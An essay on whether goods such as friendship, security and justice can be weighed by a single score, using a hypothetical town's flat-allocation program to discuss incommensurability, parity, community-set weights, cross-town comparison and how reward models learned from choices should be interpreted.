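If the flats were exactly equal, one acquaintance would tip the choice towards P. But one acquaintance seems far too little to settle a choice between living near friends and living behind a safe door. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued similarly about a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, since a slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one. Luce published an early version of the argument in 1958, and later helped to devise the ranking test that could have given Town A its scales. That test requires a tenant to rank all the flats, which the mother can't do because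 she can't rank these two.

No scoring program can match her judgments, because it would have to give P and Q the same score and score P+ above P but not above Q, which no three numbers can do. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz concludes more generally that if neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, numbers can't represent even their order. In Town A's sum, if justice keeps its weight of 0.2, the flats tie only when friendship has a weight of about 0.37. At that weight, an extra hundredth of a point of friendship puts P ahead.

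One flat may be better without the mother knowing which, and that could explain much of her hesitation, because she doesn't know whether the acquaintance will become a friend or whether anyone will ever try to force the door. But ignorance can't explain every case. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which only the taste to the chooser matters. The chooser has tried both, so she already knows how they taste to her. She may still think that neither tastes better, and adding whipped cream may improve the pie without making it better than the sorbet.

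### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that neither flat is better, that they aren't equally good, and that they don't compare overall in any other way. On the traditional definition, this makes them incomparable. If a program can justify its choice only when the chosen flat is at least as good as every alternative, it can't justify choosing either. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker test, that no alternative is better than the chosen option, and both flats pass it.

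Chang thinks the traditional definition leaves out parity, a relation in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse". They would wrongly call two equally good things incomparable because they had overlooked equality. She argues that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" make the same kind of mistake by overlooking parity.

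To show that such options are comparable, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, and then with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last. We can do the same with the flats by taking friends away from flat P one at a time until none live nearby. P still has a poor door, so it is now plainly worse than Q, and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, we can put the friends back one by one and P will still be comparable with Q. This looks suspiciously like the ancient puzzle in which one more grain never turns a few grains into a heap, although enough grains obviously do, and Chang is aware of the resemblance. In a later reply to critics, Chang also accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and so needs a further argument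 to rule vagueness out.

John Broome, another Oxford philosopher, thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because the meaning of "bald" doesn't set an exact number of hairs. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome says "better" is vague too. He treats a vague word as having many precise versions, and counts a claim as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose each acceptable set of weights is one precise version of "better home", and the new acquaintance adds 0.2 points of friendship.

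| Weights (friendship, security, justice) | Flat P | P+ | Flat Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 5.40 | 5.46 | 5.90 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 6.00 | 6.09 | 5.45 |

P+ beats P on both versions, so it is definitely better than P. But Q beats both of them on one version and loses to both on the other, so neither P nor P+ is definitely better or worse than Q. This fits the mother's hesitation well and doesn't require a fourth relation. Chang replies that hard cases, unlike borderline ones, leave a question that stipulation can't settle. We can stipulate how many hairs count as bald, and nothing further is left to resolve. If the mother stipulated that P was better, the substantive question of how the flats compare would still be open.

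Broome once had a more formal argument. Suppose Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. Broome's principle was that France must then be better. The philosopher Luke Elson refuted this with a counterexample based on his own holiday preferences. He prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks it relies on a contrived preference, and he now relies more on a puzzle about choice.

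The puzzle concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and escaping to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student can leave on Monday by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Each choice seems permissible on its own, if neither option was better on either day. Yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one. If vagueness is the explanation, one of the two choices must have been a mistake, though nothing settles which. On every precise version of "better", either leaving on Monday was better than staying, or staying was better than leaving on Tuesday.

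A program that tossed a coin in hard cases could make the same mistake, turning down P+ for Q on Monday and Q for P on Tuesday. A program with fixed weights can't, because it uses the same precise version of "better" on both days. Broome's view is therefore the most favourable to Town A, since it allows the town's weights to be one acceptable version among many. If Raz or Chang is right, the program may still choose flat P without doing anything wrong, but its scores of 6.2 and 5.3 would be misleading, and staff who told the family that P was the better flat would be saying something false.

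### What a friend refuses to compare

Raz also has an argument that doesn't depend on small improvements. He imagines someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. You would probably be indignant, partly, Raz thinks, because of what refusing symbolises. He thinks that believing companionship can't be exchanged for money is part of what qualifies someone to be a companion. Friendship seems to work the same way. If you asked a friend how much money he would take to stop seeing you, and he began to calculate, you would already have learned something about the friendship.

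Raz thinks people who choose money over companionship have only chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling but has no room for companionship. He therefore doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean everyone who chose the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that, on this view, whether the two values can be compared depends on which social conventions a person takes part in.

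A housing office isn't a party to a family's friendships, so it betrays nobody by asking how two flats would affect those friendships. A judge in a custody case similarly considers a child's bond with each parent. But Raz's argument does affect how the office can get its numbers. If it asks a tenant how many points of security would make up for losing her best friend, it asks her to do what Raz thinks a friend refuses to do. Asking her to choose between two flats is less objectionable, even though her answer may bear on the same trade-off.

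A third party's measurements can also change the relationship they are meant to record. In Justice Everywhere's *Can Grading Love & Care be an Injustice?*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog imagines a popular app that scores people from 0 to 100 on how well they care for elderly relatives. The relatives might then receive acts calculated to improve their wellbeing, which are not quite the love and care they had a claim to. In the comments, the philosopher Tom Parr suspects that Herzog is really objecting to bad proxies. Anca Gheaus suggests that a state could help without scoring anyone, by creating jobs so that the young don't all move away, or building places where people can meet, and later asking residents whether they are still lonely. She admits that this could show whether everyone has enough close relationships, but not whether those relationships are fairly distributed, so it wouldn't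 give a housing office enough information to choose between two families.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that we should value different goods in different ways. Suppose you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson holds that in ordinary moral thinking, you would consider what you owe to your mother and to your friend rather than compare their overall value. She argues that if comparing two goods serves no practical purpose, the claim that one is better is neither true nor false.

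But a housing office does have a practical purpose, because it must allocate two flats, so a comparison may be justified by Anderson's own test. Her argument works better as advice about which question to ask first. The office may owe every family a door that locks, whatever else a flat offers. When two families have equally strong claims to the same flat, though, the office has to compare something, and being outside the friendships doesn't make that easier. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe a social planner who feels to some extent that one state of affairs is better than another and to some extent that it is worse, and who may be unable to turn these feelings into a clear preference.

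### Outrage at the wrong kind of trade

Raz relies on our knowing how we would react to an offer for our spouse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues tested such reactions in experiments published in 2000. They studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs a value people treat as sacred, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money.

In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Other participants read a version in which the administrator could save only one of two sick boys. Tetlock's team called the second choice a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought, then asked participants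 what they thought of him.

In the taboo version, participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he finally paid for Johnny's operation, whereas in the tragic version they thought better of him for taking a long time. The first result fits Raz's account of friendship, since participants seemed to treat even considering the price as an offence. But the administrator was an official with a budget, not Johnny's father, so people seem to extend the ban on calculating to third parties, whether or not Raz's argument gives them a reason to.

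These reactions matter in practice. A town that priced its residents' friendships in pounds could lose their trust, and residents angry at the question would give answers useless for estimating a rate. But the reactions don't show that no rate exists, or that the administrator was wrong to think about the choice. The hospital's other needs presumably include other patients. If the story had named one of them, the trade-off would have been tragic rather than taboo, and people would have thought better of him for deliberating at length, even though the money would have bought the same things.

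Town A's sum weighs friendship, security and justice against each other rather than against money, so it is more like a tragic trade-off. If Tetlock's findings carry over, residents may object less to the weighing itself than to a program doing it in a fraction of a second.

### One choice does not make a rate

People do choose between friendship, justice and security. A family that moves away from its friends to a safer street gives up some friendship for some security, and a housing office makes trades like this for other people every week. Economists tend to conclude that these choices imply rates, and that a town that refuses to state its rates is only hiding them. The designers of the Human Development Index, for example, set rates without meaning to.

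Their formula, however, applied to every country, and a single choice implies much less. Flat P offers four more points of friendship than flat Q, three fewer of security and one fewer of justice. If housing staff who score flats in this way choose P, all that follows is

4 × friendship weight > 3 × security weight + justice weight

Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy this, including some that give security more weight than friendship, such as 0.40 for friendship, 0.41 for security and 0.19 for justice. Even this weak conclusion assumes that the staff thought P was better. In Goodman's example, Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. Under a standard economic model, her choice implies that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet, and that she will tend to choose pie with whipped cream over sorbet. If the desserts are on a par for her, neither inference is safe.

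The office's choices imply a rate only if they are consistent. Suppose it decides two more cases in which justice makes no difference. It moves a couple with a new baby to a flat with four more points of friendship than the alternative and three fewer of security. It moves a man who has been burgled twice to a flat with two more points of security than the alternative and three fewer of friendship. The couple's case implies that a point of security is worth less than 1.33 points of friendship, and the man's case implies that it is worth more than 1.5. No single rate fits both decisions, though both seem sensible.

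A defender of rates can reply that the circumstances differ, and give people who have been burgled a conditional weight. That is a good answer if the same condition will apply to many later cases. But if every new case needs its own condition, the rate only restates what the office decided.

Rates can also vary without any conflict between choices. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, warn robot designers that a thing's value often doesn't rise in proportion to its quantity. A first car may be very useful and a tenth hardly at all. Some things matter only up to a threshold. For example, a person who is capable enough has the full right to run her own life, and becoming more capable gives her no further right. Much of a front door's value also depends on a threshold, since a lock that nearly works is of little use. A more complicated formula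 could meet these objections to a constant rate.

The way researchers ask can also change the rate they find. Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who report that people's preferences differ systematically depending on whether they choose between two options or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people often construct a preference while answering. If so, a survey of residents may partly create the rate it measures.

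Still, the argument from choice gives an office that allocates thousands of flats a reason to adopt a rate as its own rule, even if no correct rate existed beforehand. The office owes similar families similar treatment. If it gave up a little security for a lot of friendship in one case, the next similar family can fairly ask why it won't do so again.

### Can a machine make a hard choice?

Adopting such a rule resembles what Chang recommends for options on a par. She thinks that the reasons we get from the facts run out in these cases, but that a person can create a new reason by committing herself to something. For example, Sartre's student could commit himself to his mother, and would then have more reason to stay on Tuesday too. Broome replies that this helps only sometimes, because people can also choose without committing themselves, and because the values they create may conflict with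 others in the same way.

Goodman uses Chang's theory to argue that AI systems cannot and should not resolve some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. If two options are on a par, no pair of numbers represents how they compare. In Goodman's view, a system cannot commit itself either, since only people can. This would also undermine attempts to learn a person's values from her choices.

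Goodman's main example is choosing a definition of fairness for a hiring algorithm. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to men and women, while others care more about whether the results are equal. Researchers have proposed more than twenty formal definitions, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions, including that a given score should mean the same for both groups, generally can't all hold together. Goodman infers that some of these definitions are on a par. But the proof shows only that designers have to give something up. It leaves open whether one definition is better than the others for hiring. To show parity, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement argument, with two definitions that remain hard to choose between even after one gets slightly better.

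Goodman holds that a program can't commit itself, but he allows that people can commit themselves to a view of fairness and then build it into a system. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that this will work. A robot whose designers told it always to prefer one option to another doesn't detect that the choice was hard, and it may face a new hard case when the rejected option improves. They also question whether designers have the right kind of authority, since someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but doesn't thereby cast anyone's vote.

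This is a fair criticism of an engineer who picks the weights, but less so of Town A, which has the authority to make rules for its own housing. Councils regularly pass rules for cases that haven't come up yet. Laitinen and Sahlgren have a stronger argument about cases that nobody foresaw. Before Town A added its condition about threats, it had not made any decision about threatened families for the program to carry out.

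Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider letting a robot treat both options as good enough and choose by coin flip. They think this deserves a closer look, but the robot would first have to recognise that a choice was hard. Parity makes that difficult to learn. P can be on a par with Q, and Q with P+, although P+ is better than P. The relation between two options therefore doesn't follow from a grade for each, so a training set would need to record how people judge pairs of options. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of scores doesn't solve the problem either, and offers a proof that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

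### Are there no correct weights?

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them can't be resolved without losing something important. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this view to criticise the main methods of AI alignment, which train a system towards a fixed statement of human values, such as a reward function or a list of principles. A function that gives every outcome a number also ranks all outcomes. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, human values don't provide such a ranking, so no function can represent them completely. On this reading, there is no right set of weights to find.

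Spizzirri concludes too quickly that options without a common measure cannot be ranked. Television and falling in love have no common unit, but most people can still rank them. To show that some options have no order, he must use the small-improvement argument and show that the cases are not just vague. If he can do both, it follows that a complete scoring function misrepresents human values.

Berlin's view is compatible with there being many acceptable weights and many unacceptable ones. A town that gave security a weight of zero, for example, would send a family under threat to a flat with no lock to gain one acquaintance. We can see that this is wrong without a common unit for security and friendship.

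Spizzirri anticipates the reply that a system could keep several goals separate and discard only options that are clearly worse than another, as the algorithm for Hospital del Mar does with treatments. He answers that the system must still pick one of the remaining options in one of three ways. Using hidden weights would reintroduce the common measure, choosing arbitrarily would give up the claim to follow human values, and asking a person every time is too slow. This is a strong objection to picking at random from everything that remains, which can include some very bad options. But if the system has narrowed the list to options that are on a par or incomparable, an arbitrary choice among them needn't go against anybody's values, because those values don't favour any other option over the one chosen. A single choice doesn't imply hidden weights either, as the housing office's decisions showed.

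Spizzirri's larger conclusion is that the danger lies in adopting a statement of values and then not letting it change. He has other arguments for this, including that AI systems will change what words such as "consent" mean in practice. Berlin's view adds little to them, because if no weights are correct this year, a new set next year won't be correct either. Town A may still have good reason to revise its weights, since the people who live under them may no longer want to be bound by what they or their predecessors decided.

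## Can each community have its own scale?

Even if no set of weights is correct for everyone, a town may be entitled to set its own. Some philosophers of measurement go further and want communities to also help define the goods and choose how to measure them. They argue that words such as "wellbeing" both describe and evaluate, as "friendship" and "justice" do. Experts who define such a word on their own therefore decide a moral question for everyone they measure.

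### Measuring with the people measured

Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, wanted to know what thriving means for them and whether its work helps them thrive. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the wellbeing researcher Mark Fabian worked with the charity on an answer. More than 1,500 people who had used its services answered an opening survey. Four people who had lived in hardship, five members of staff and three academics then interviewed one another and drafted a theory of thriving, which a larger group revised in a workshop.

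The participants agreed on a three-part model, which Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents as a tree. The roots (material needs) and the soil (justice) are the means of thriving. The trunk and branches are the process, because people grow in their own ways, and the leaves are the outcomes. In this model, justice is a condition for everything else, and there is no rate at which more justice could make up for unmet material needs.

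The participants did not agree on a numerical scale. They drafted possible survey questions but concluded that different parts of Turn2us' work needed different measures. The charity had found that surveys of people's capabilities were too demanding for someone desperate for money, while general questions about wellbeing barely detected the changes its help had made. The 17 people who answered the closing survey liked the result, but they are too few to represent the 1,500 who answered the first one. Turn2us adds in *Our Model of Thriving* that other organisations may need further rounds of joint work before the theory suits them.

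Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic (2024) describe their work with Foundry, a network of health centres for people aged 12 to 24 in British Columbia, Canada, in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement*. Foundry's clinics already used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks and adds up the answers. The original version asks about trouble concentrating on a newspaper, which few teenagers read. Staff doubted that the scores helped them treat anyone, and the questionnaire's list of problems fitted badly with therapy that builds on a client's strengths. Managers wanted measurements partly to show funders what the network achieved.

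Rodriguez Duque and colleagues propose a cycle of five steps called "ethical iterations". The people involved identify the values built into a measure, collect evidence about its effects, and find out what matters to those it affects. They then revise the values using that evidence, and finally change the measure or the way they use it. At Foundry they could reword some questions, drop others, choose a different questionnaire, or keep the PHQ-9 and talk through the answers with each client. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues report no decision to adopt any of these options. They completed a draft guidebook and a training course, which they tried out with 21 clinicians.

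They also claim, more boldly, that a mismatch of values gives people reason to doubt the measurement itself, not just its usefulness. A broken finger may matter far more to a violinist than to a philosopher, so whoever writes a questionnaire about physical functioning has to decide how much fingers count. Depression likewise has several meanings, and a questionnaire can be accurate only for the meaning someone has chosen. This is a good argument for giving a community a say in what to measure, but it doesn't show that the thing chosen comes in amounts. Neither project produced a local scale that could be tested for this.

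### The earthquake objection

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues against the idea behind both projects. This idea, which he calls the alignment approach, is that a measure is politically legitimate if its designers followed a procedure that brought their value-laden choices into line with the values of the people concerned. A choice is value-laden, in his sense, if the evidence doesn't force it and it has morally significant consequences. For example, the carbon dioxide from making a phone can count against the country that made the phone or the country that bought it. The evidence doesn't settle which, but the answer affects who gets the blame. The evidence doesn't settle the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit either, but that choice isn't value-laden because it has no morally significant consequences.

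According to Ohnesorge, supporters of alignment have never defended their assumption that researchers can reach a successful quantitative scale by many routes, including a different one for each community's values. He defines a successful scale as at least an interval scale, whose distances stay stable in controlled conditions and agree closely across instruments and circumstances. Physical scientists often needed decades or centuries to achieve one. If very few routes lead to such a scale, a community that chooses its route by its values will probably not reach one.

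The projects with Turn2us and Foundry can't support the premise, because nobody has shown that wellbeing or mental health is a quantity. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues come closest to defending it. They say that theories of how people answer questionnaires are so loose that a measure can develop in many different ways. But theories that loose rule out very little, so they give no assurance that any of the resulting measures would measure a quantity.

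Ohnesorge tests the premise on earthquake size, which people cared about and scientists succeeded in quantifying. The old intensity scales, based on signs such as panic and falling plaster, were close to being a community's own measure. Residents reported what they had felt, and the levels tracked the damage they feared. Intensity maps showed where people should build differently or move away. But no one could say whether the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9, and the signs didn't always rise together. The same shock in the same street could get one level from a seismograph and another from the state of the buildings.

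Richter's magnitude scale gave each earthquake a single number, whereas intensity varies from place to place. Its successor uses the earthquake's moment:

moment = rigidity of the rock × area of the fault that slipped × distance it slipped

If two faults in the same kind of rock slip over equal areas, the one that slips two metres has twice the moment of the one that slips one metre. Differences in moment have a physical meaning, and instruments in different regions give consistent results. But moment measures what happened underground, while a resident wants to know how hard her house will shake. Moment helped so little in mapping that risk that seismologists in this century had to revive intensity scales based on residents' reports.

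In Ohnesorge's view, seismologists made "size" measurable by changing what it meant and leaving residents' concerns out of the design. He thinks this creates a dilemma. If quantifying something usually means redefining it in ways that no longer serve the people concerned, and measures must serve those people's values, then scientists should often not quantify at all. Ohnesorge doesn't recommend that, and would rather replace the demand that measures serve people's values with another test of legitimacy. Researchers could then depart from those values as long as the finished scale served people's interests in the medium or long term. He leaves the details of that test for later.

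One history can show that the premise sometimes fails, but Ohnesorge says it fails "frequently", which would take more cases to show. A simpler and stronger objection to local scales doesn't depend on seismology. Suppose everyone in Town A votes that the step from 2 to 3 in friendship is as large as the step from 7 to 8. If the numbers count friends within walking distance, each step is already one friend and the vote is unnecessary. If they stand for friendship itself, the vote can't make the steps equal, just as residents of an earthquake zone couldn't have made the steps between intensity levels equal by agreeing to. Voting can't change how much of something there is, though a community can decide what to count and what it will accept in exchange.

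### Does a decision need a scientific scale?

Town A, however, wants to allocate flats, not discover the laws of friendship, and Ohnesorge's own example suggests that a number can help with a practical decision without meeting his standard. Intensity scales never became quantitative, yet they guided building rules. An engineer who requires stronger walls wherever the intensity reached level 8 uses only the order of the levels. Town A's weighted sum needs more than order, but the extra structure could come from a rule instead of a discovery.

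In the decathlon, official tables turn times and distances into points, and the athlete with the highest total wins. A point in the shot put isn't meant to represent the same amount of some common athletic quality as a point in the 1,500 metres. Athletics officials set the conversion rates, the athletes know them in advance, and the total is an acceptable way to choose a winner. Town A could similarly present its weights as a rule that one point of friendship counts for as much as 1.7 points of security in this office's decisions.

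Under a rule like that, two staff members who score the same flat should give it similar levels, and residents should accept the trade-offs that the weights imply. The town can check whether residents accept them by showing them twenty pairs of real flats with close scores and asking which flat in each pair the family should get. If residents often disagree with the program, then regardless of what friendship really is, the weights or the levels are wrong for this town.

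The comparison with sport is imperfect because the tables define who wins a decathlon, but no table defines a good home. A family in the wrong flat will be lonely even if the office followed its rule perfectly. A number made only for decisions also can't support a report that friendship in Town A rose by 10 per cent last year, and it can't be used in the next town.

### When a national fund compares two towns

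Town A gives flat P a score of 6.2 and Town B gives flat Q a score of 6.1, each using its own weights. A national fund can pay to raise security by two points in one of these flats and wants to know which town would gain more.

| | Weight for security | Gain in the flat's score |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Town B | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Town A, with all its weights doubled | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Town B seems to gain more until Town A doubles all its weights, which changes none of Town A's own decisions. The fund could prevent this by requiring every town's weights to add up to 1, but the towns would still have no common unit. Like Schwartz's corrected ratings, the weights would then show a town's priorities but not how much it cared overall.

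Economists have long had the same difficulty with individuals. Kenneth Arrow, whose *Social Choice and Individual Values* appeared in 1951, thought that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no meaning, so he asked what a society could do with people's rankings alone. Majority voting is an obvious method, but it can go in circles. Here three towns rank three projects that the fund might pay for:

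| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Playground | Street lights | Fairer waiting list |
| Town B | Street lights | Fairer waiting list | Playground |
| Town C | Fairer waiting list | Playground | Street lights |

Two of the three towns prefer the playground to the lights, two prefer the lights to the waiting list, and two prefer the waiting list to the playground, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule puts one option above another whenever everybody does, and ranks each pair only by how people rank that pair, it must make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

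The towns have scores as well as rankings, but in 1970 Amartya Sen showed that scores alone don't help as long as each person's scores (here, each town's) can be rescaled separately. The fund also needs some way to compare scores between towns. If it can compare how well off the towns are, it can help the worst-off. To find out which town gains more, it has to be able to compare their gains, which would also let it add the gains up.

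Sen also pointed out that the comparison need not be exact. We can judge that the burning of Rome did more harm to the other Romans than good to Nero without knowing exactly how to weigh his pleasure against their suffering. The fund's officials might agree that a point on Town A's scale, with its original weights, is worth between half a point and two points on Town B's. Town A's gain of 0.6 is then worth between 0.3 and 1.2 of Town B's points. Since Town B would gain 1.0, the officials can't tell which gain is larger. If the work in Town B added three points of security instead of two, its gain would be 1.5, which is larger than Town A's at every rate the officials allow.

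The officials can't get those limits from the towns' own scores. They need evidence that covers both towns, such as the number of break-ins each project would prevent, and they must decide how much a break-in matters in each town. That decision is another value judgment, and it affects every town that might receive the money. If towns are entitled to set their own weights because their residents live with the results, they have a similar claim to a say in the fund's standard.

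### Forty million choices about car crashes

The best-known evidence that moral weights differ between countries comes from the Moral Machine, an online game whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Players saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose who should die. The designers varied features such as the number of people, their age and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The game gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, players tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

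The strength of these preferences varied. The researchers sorted countries into three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China, than in the other two.

The results don't give any country a weight for friendship or justice. For age, they record how much more often people spared the young, so, like the weights in the kidney experiment, they reflect how widely people agree, not how much anyone cares. The respondents were also volunteers with internet access, and young men were heavily overrepresented, so the results for Japan, for example, describe only the Japanese people who chose to play.

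Another criticism is that players had to choose one group or the other, so someone who thought age should count for nothing had no direct way to say so. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most respondents preferred to treat people equally when given that option. Many people may therefore have wanted age to have zero weight, which the original game was badly suited to detect.

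Awad and some of his colleagues published a related study in the same year, with 70,000 participants in 42 countries. It used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. In every country, participants found it more acceptable to divert the trolley towards one person than to push someone into its path, but the proportion who accepted each act varied a good deal between countries. Although the study wasn't an independent repeat of the car experiment, it suggests that countries can rank acts in the same order and still differ in their numbers, as a defender of local weights would expect.

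### From "valued here" to "valuable"

A survey or the minutes of a council meeting could confirm that Town A gives friendship a weight of 0.5, but without a further assumption, no survey could confirm that friendship deserves that weight. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) criticises users of the Moral Machine for missing this difference. The Moral Machine's data describe what people say they want a car to do. Some of the project's researchers later proposed a system in which a machine makes ethical decisions by, in effect, taking a vote, which treats the data as guidance about what the car ought to do.

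LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers, so it needs right answers. Philosophers use moral dilemmas because plausible theories disagree about them. If a car scored 95 per cent on the Moral Machine, that would show only that its choices mostly matched the players', but its manufacturer could still advertise it as more ethical than a rival's. Treating the answers as correct also assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Many philosophers reject that view, some because they hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, others because they hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there are moral facts, no set of test cases could cover all the rare situations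 in the world.

LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a high score on an ethics benchmark doesn't make a system ethical, but "impossible" is too strong a word for such benchmarks. The argument from rare situations would also rule out driving tests, which are worth having even though they cover very few of the things that can happen on a road. Doubt about whether moral facts exist is a reason to distrust a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that none could work. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask how far a system is aligned with certain values, and whose values those are, because values are "unambiguously relative". That question is clearer, and data can help to answer it, but as they acknowledge, it leaves open which values a system ought to follow.

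Moral relativists can infer "valuable" from "valued here" because they hold that a claim about what friendship deserves is true or false only by the standards of some community. By Town A's standards, friendship deserves a weight of 0.5. A serious drawback of this view is that a resident who says the town has always cared too little about security must be wrong, unless she can appeal to some other standard the town already accepts. She may also belong to a tenants' association, a church and a country that each have different weights, and relativism gives her no way to decide which of them counts.

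For a realist, the town's weights are at most evidence of how much weight the goods deserve. The evidence is better if residents know the flats, think for themselves and have nothing to gain from the answer. A realist can still support different weights in different places. A good lock does more for people in a town with many burglaries, so an extra point of security may deserve more weight there. The differences between countries in the Moral Machine therefore don't refute realism, though even complete agreement wouldn't have proved it.

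Proceduralists judge a town's weights by how the town chose them. If the procedure was fair, the weights have authority even if a wiser town would have chosen others, much as a law binds citizens who voted against it. So if Town A chose its weights fairly, its housing office should use 0.5 for friendship, though whether friendship deserves that weight remains open. The office only needs to know which weight to use when it allocates flats, which makes proceduralism the most promising defence of community-specific weights. But this defence depends heavily on the fairness of the procedure, and so on who takes part.

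### Who belongs, and who can refuse?

Ohnesorge distinguishes narrow from wide answers to the question of whose values should guide a measure. The projects with Turn2us and Foundry are narrow, because they involve the people who use a service, those who provide it and the researchers. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder prefers a wide answer, the democratic public as a whole. He fears that scientists who adapt their measures to particular groups will lose everyone else's trust, and he would exclude only plainly anti-democratic values such as racism.

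In Town A, the answer may differ from one good to another. The town's justice level measures how fair an allocation is to the other households waiting for a flat. Some of those households may live outside the town, perhaps because they couldn't get a flat there. If only current residents vote, the households outside have no say in the weight given to justice, even though a low weight would hurt them.

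Even when more people vote, some will be outvoted. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues assume, to keep their account simple, that the values of everyone involved can be reconciled, and leave lasting conflicts to later work. A dozen people who meet repeatedly, as they did at Turn2us, may well reach a consensus, but a whole town won't. The town can publish its reasons and vote again in two years, but until then the program will keep applying weights that some tenants reject.

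The town could make this easier to accept by setting only the weights that have to be shared. How a family balances friendship against security is largely its own business, so Town A could fix justice at 0.2 and let each family divide the remaining 0.8. A family that gave 0.3 to friendship and 0.5 to security would get flat Q, by 5.9 to 5.4. Family members may still disagree, as when a mother wants the safer flat and her teenage son wants to stay near his friends. But the family can't set its own weight for justice, because a lower one would harm households still on the waiting list.

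## What do the numbers mean when a machine learns them from choices?

A family that may divide 0.8 between friendship and security still has to pick the two numbers, and few people think about friendship in numbers. But most people could look round two flats and say which they would rather live in. A program that had seen enough of these choices could work out weights that fit them. This is value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or words so that a machine can act on it. Companies already use it to train chatbots. The learned weights can look just like Town A's, but nobody set them, and what they mean depends on assumptions about how people choose.

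### From choices to rewards

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney researchers used to give each kind of patient a weight. In machine learning, developers usually work with the natural logarithm of that weight and call it a reward, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. A reward function is the rule that gives a learning system a number for each outcome, and training teaches the system to make that number large. With rewards, the model becomes

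probability of choosing P over Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(P's reward − Q's reward))

If we treat Town A's scores of 6.2 and 5.3 as rewards, the difference is 0.9, and the model predicts that residents will choose flat P 71 per cent of the time. A learning program instead starts from the choices and searches for the rewards that would have made them most likely. If 71 out of 100 residents chose P, the program would infer a difference of ln(71 ÷ 29), or about 0.9.

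Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the difference at 0.9, so the prediction stays at 71 per cent. Doubling both rewards raises the difference to 1.8 and the prediction to 86 per cent. The doubled rewards would still rank P first but would no longer fit the residents' choices, whereas Town A could double all the weights in its weighted sum without affecting any decision. So a learned gap of 0.9 means that choices split 71 to 29. It measures how consistently people choose P, not how much more friendship they would find there.

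The kidney weights had the same limit. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the model gives the probability that people prefer one response to another, but not how strongly they prefer it. If 99 out of 100 residents would take a flat because its doorbell is newer, the learned difference is 4.6, more than ten times the 0.4 learned from a 60 to 40 split between living near friends and having a good lock.

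When a chatbot is trained, people compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices determine the rewards even less. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the answers the trained system should give. If each family's application is a prompt, the program could add 5 to the reward for every flat on one family's list and 50 to the reward for every flat on another's. It would still pick the right flat for each family, but nobody could use its rewards to judge which family was better housed.

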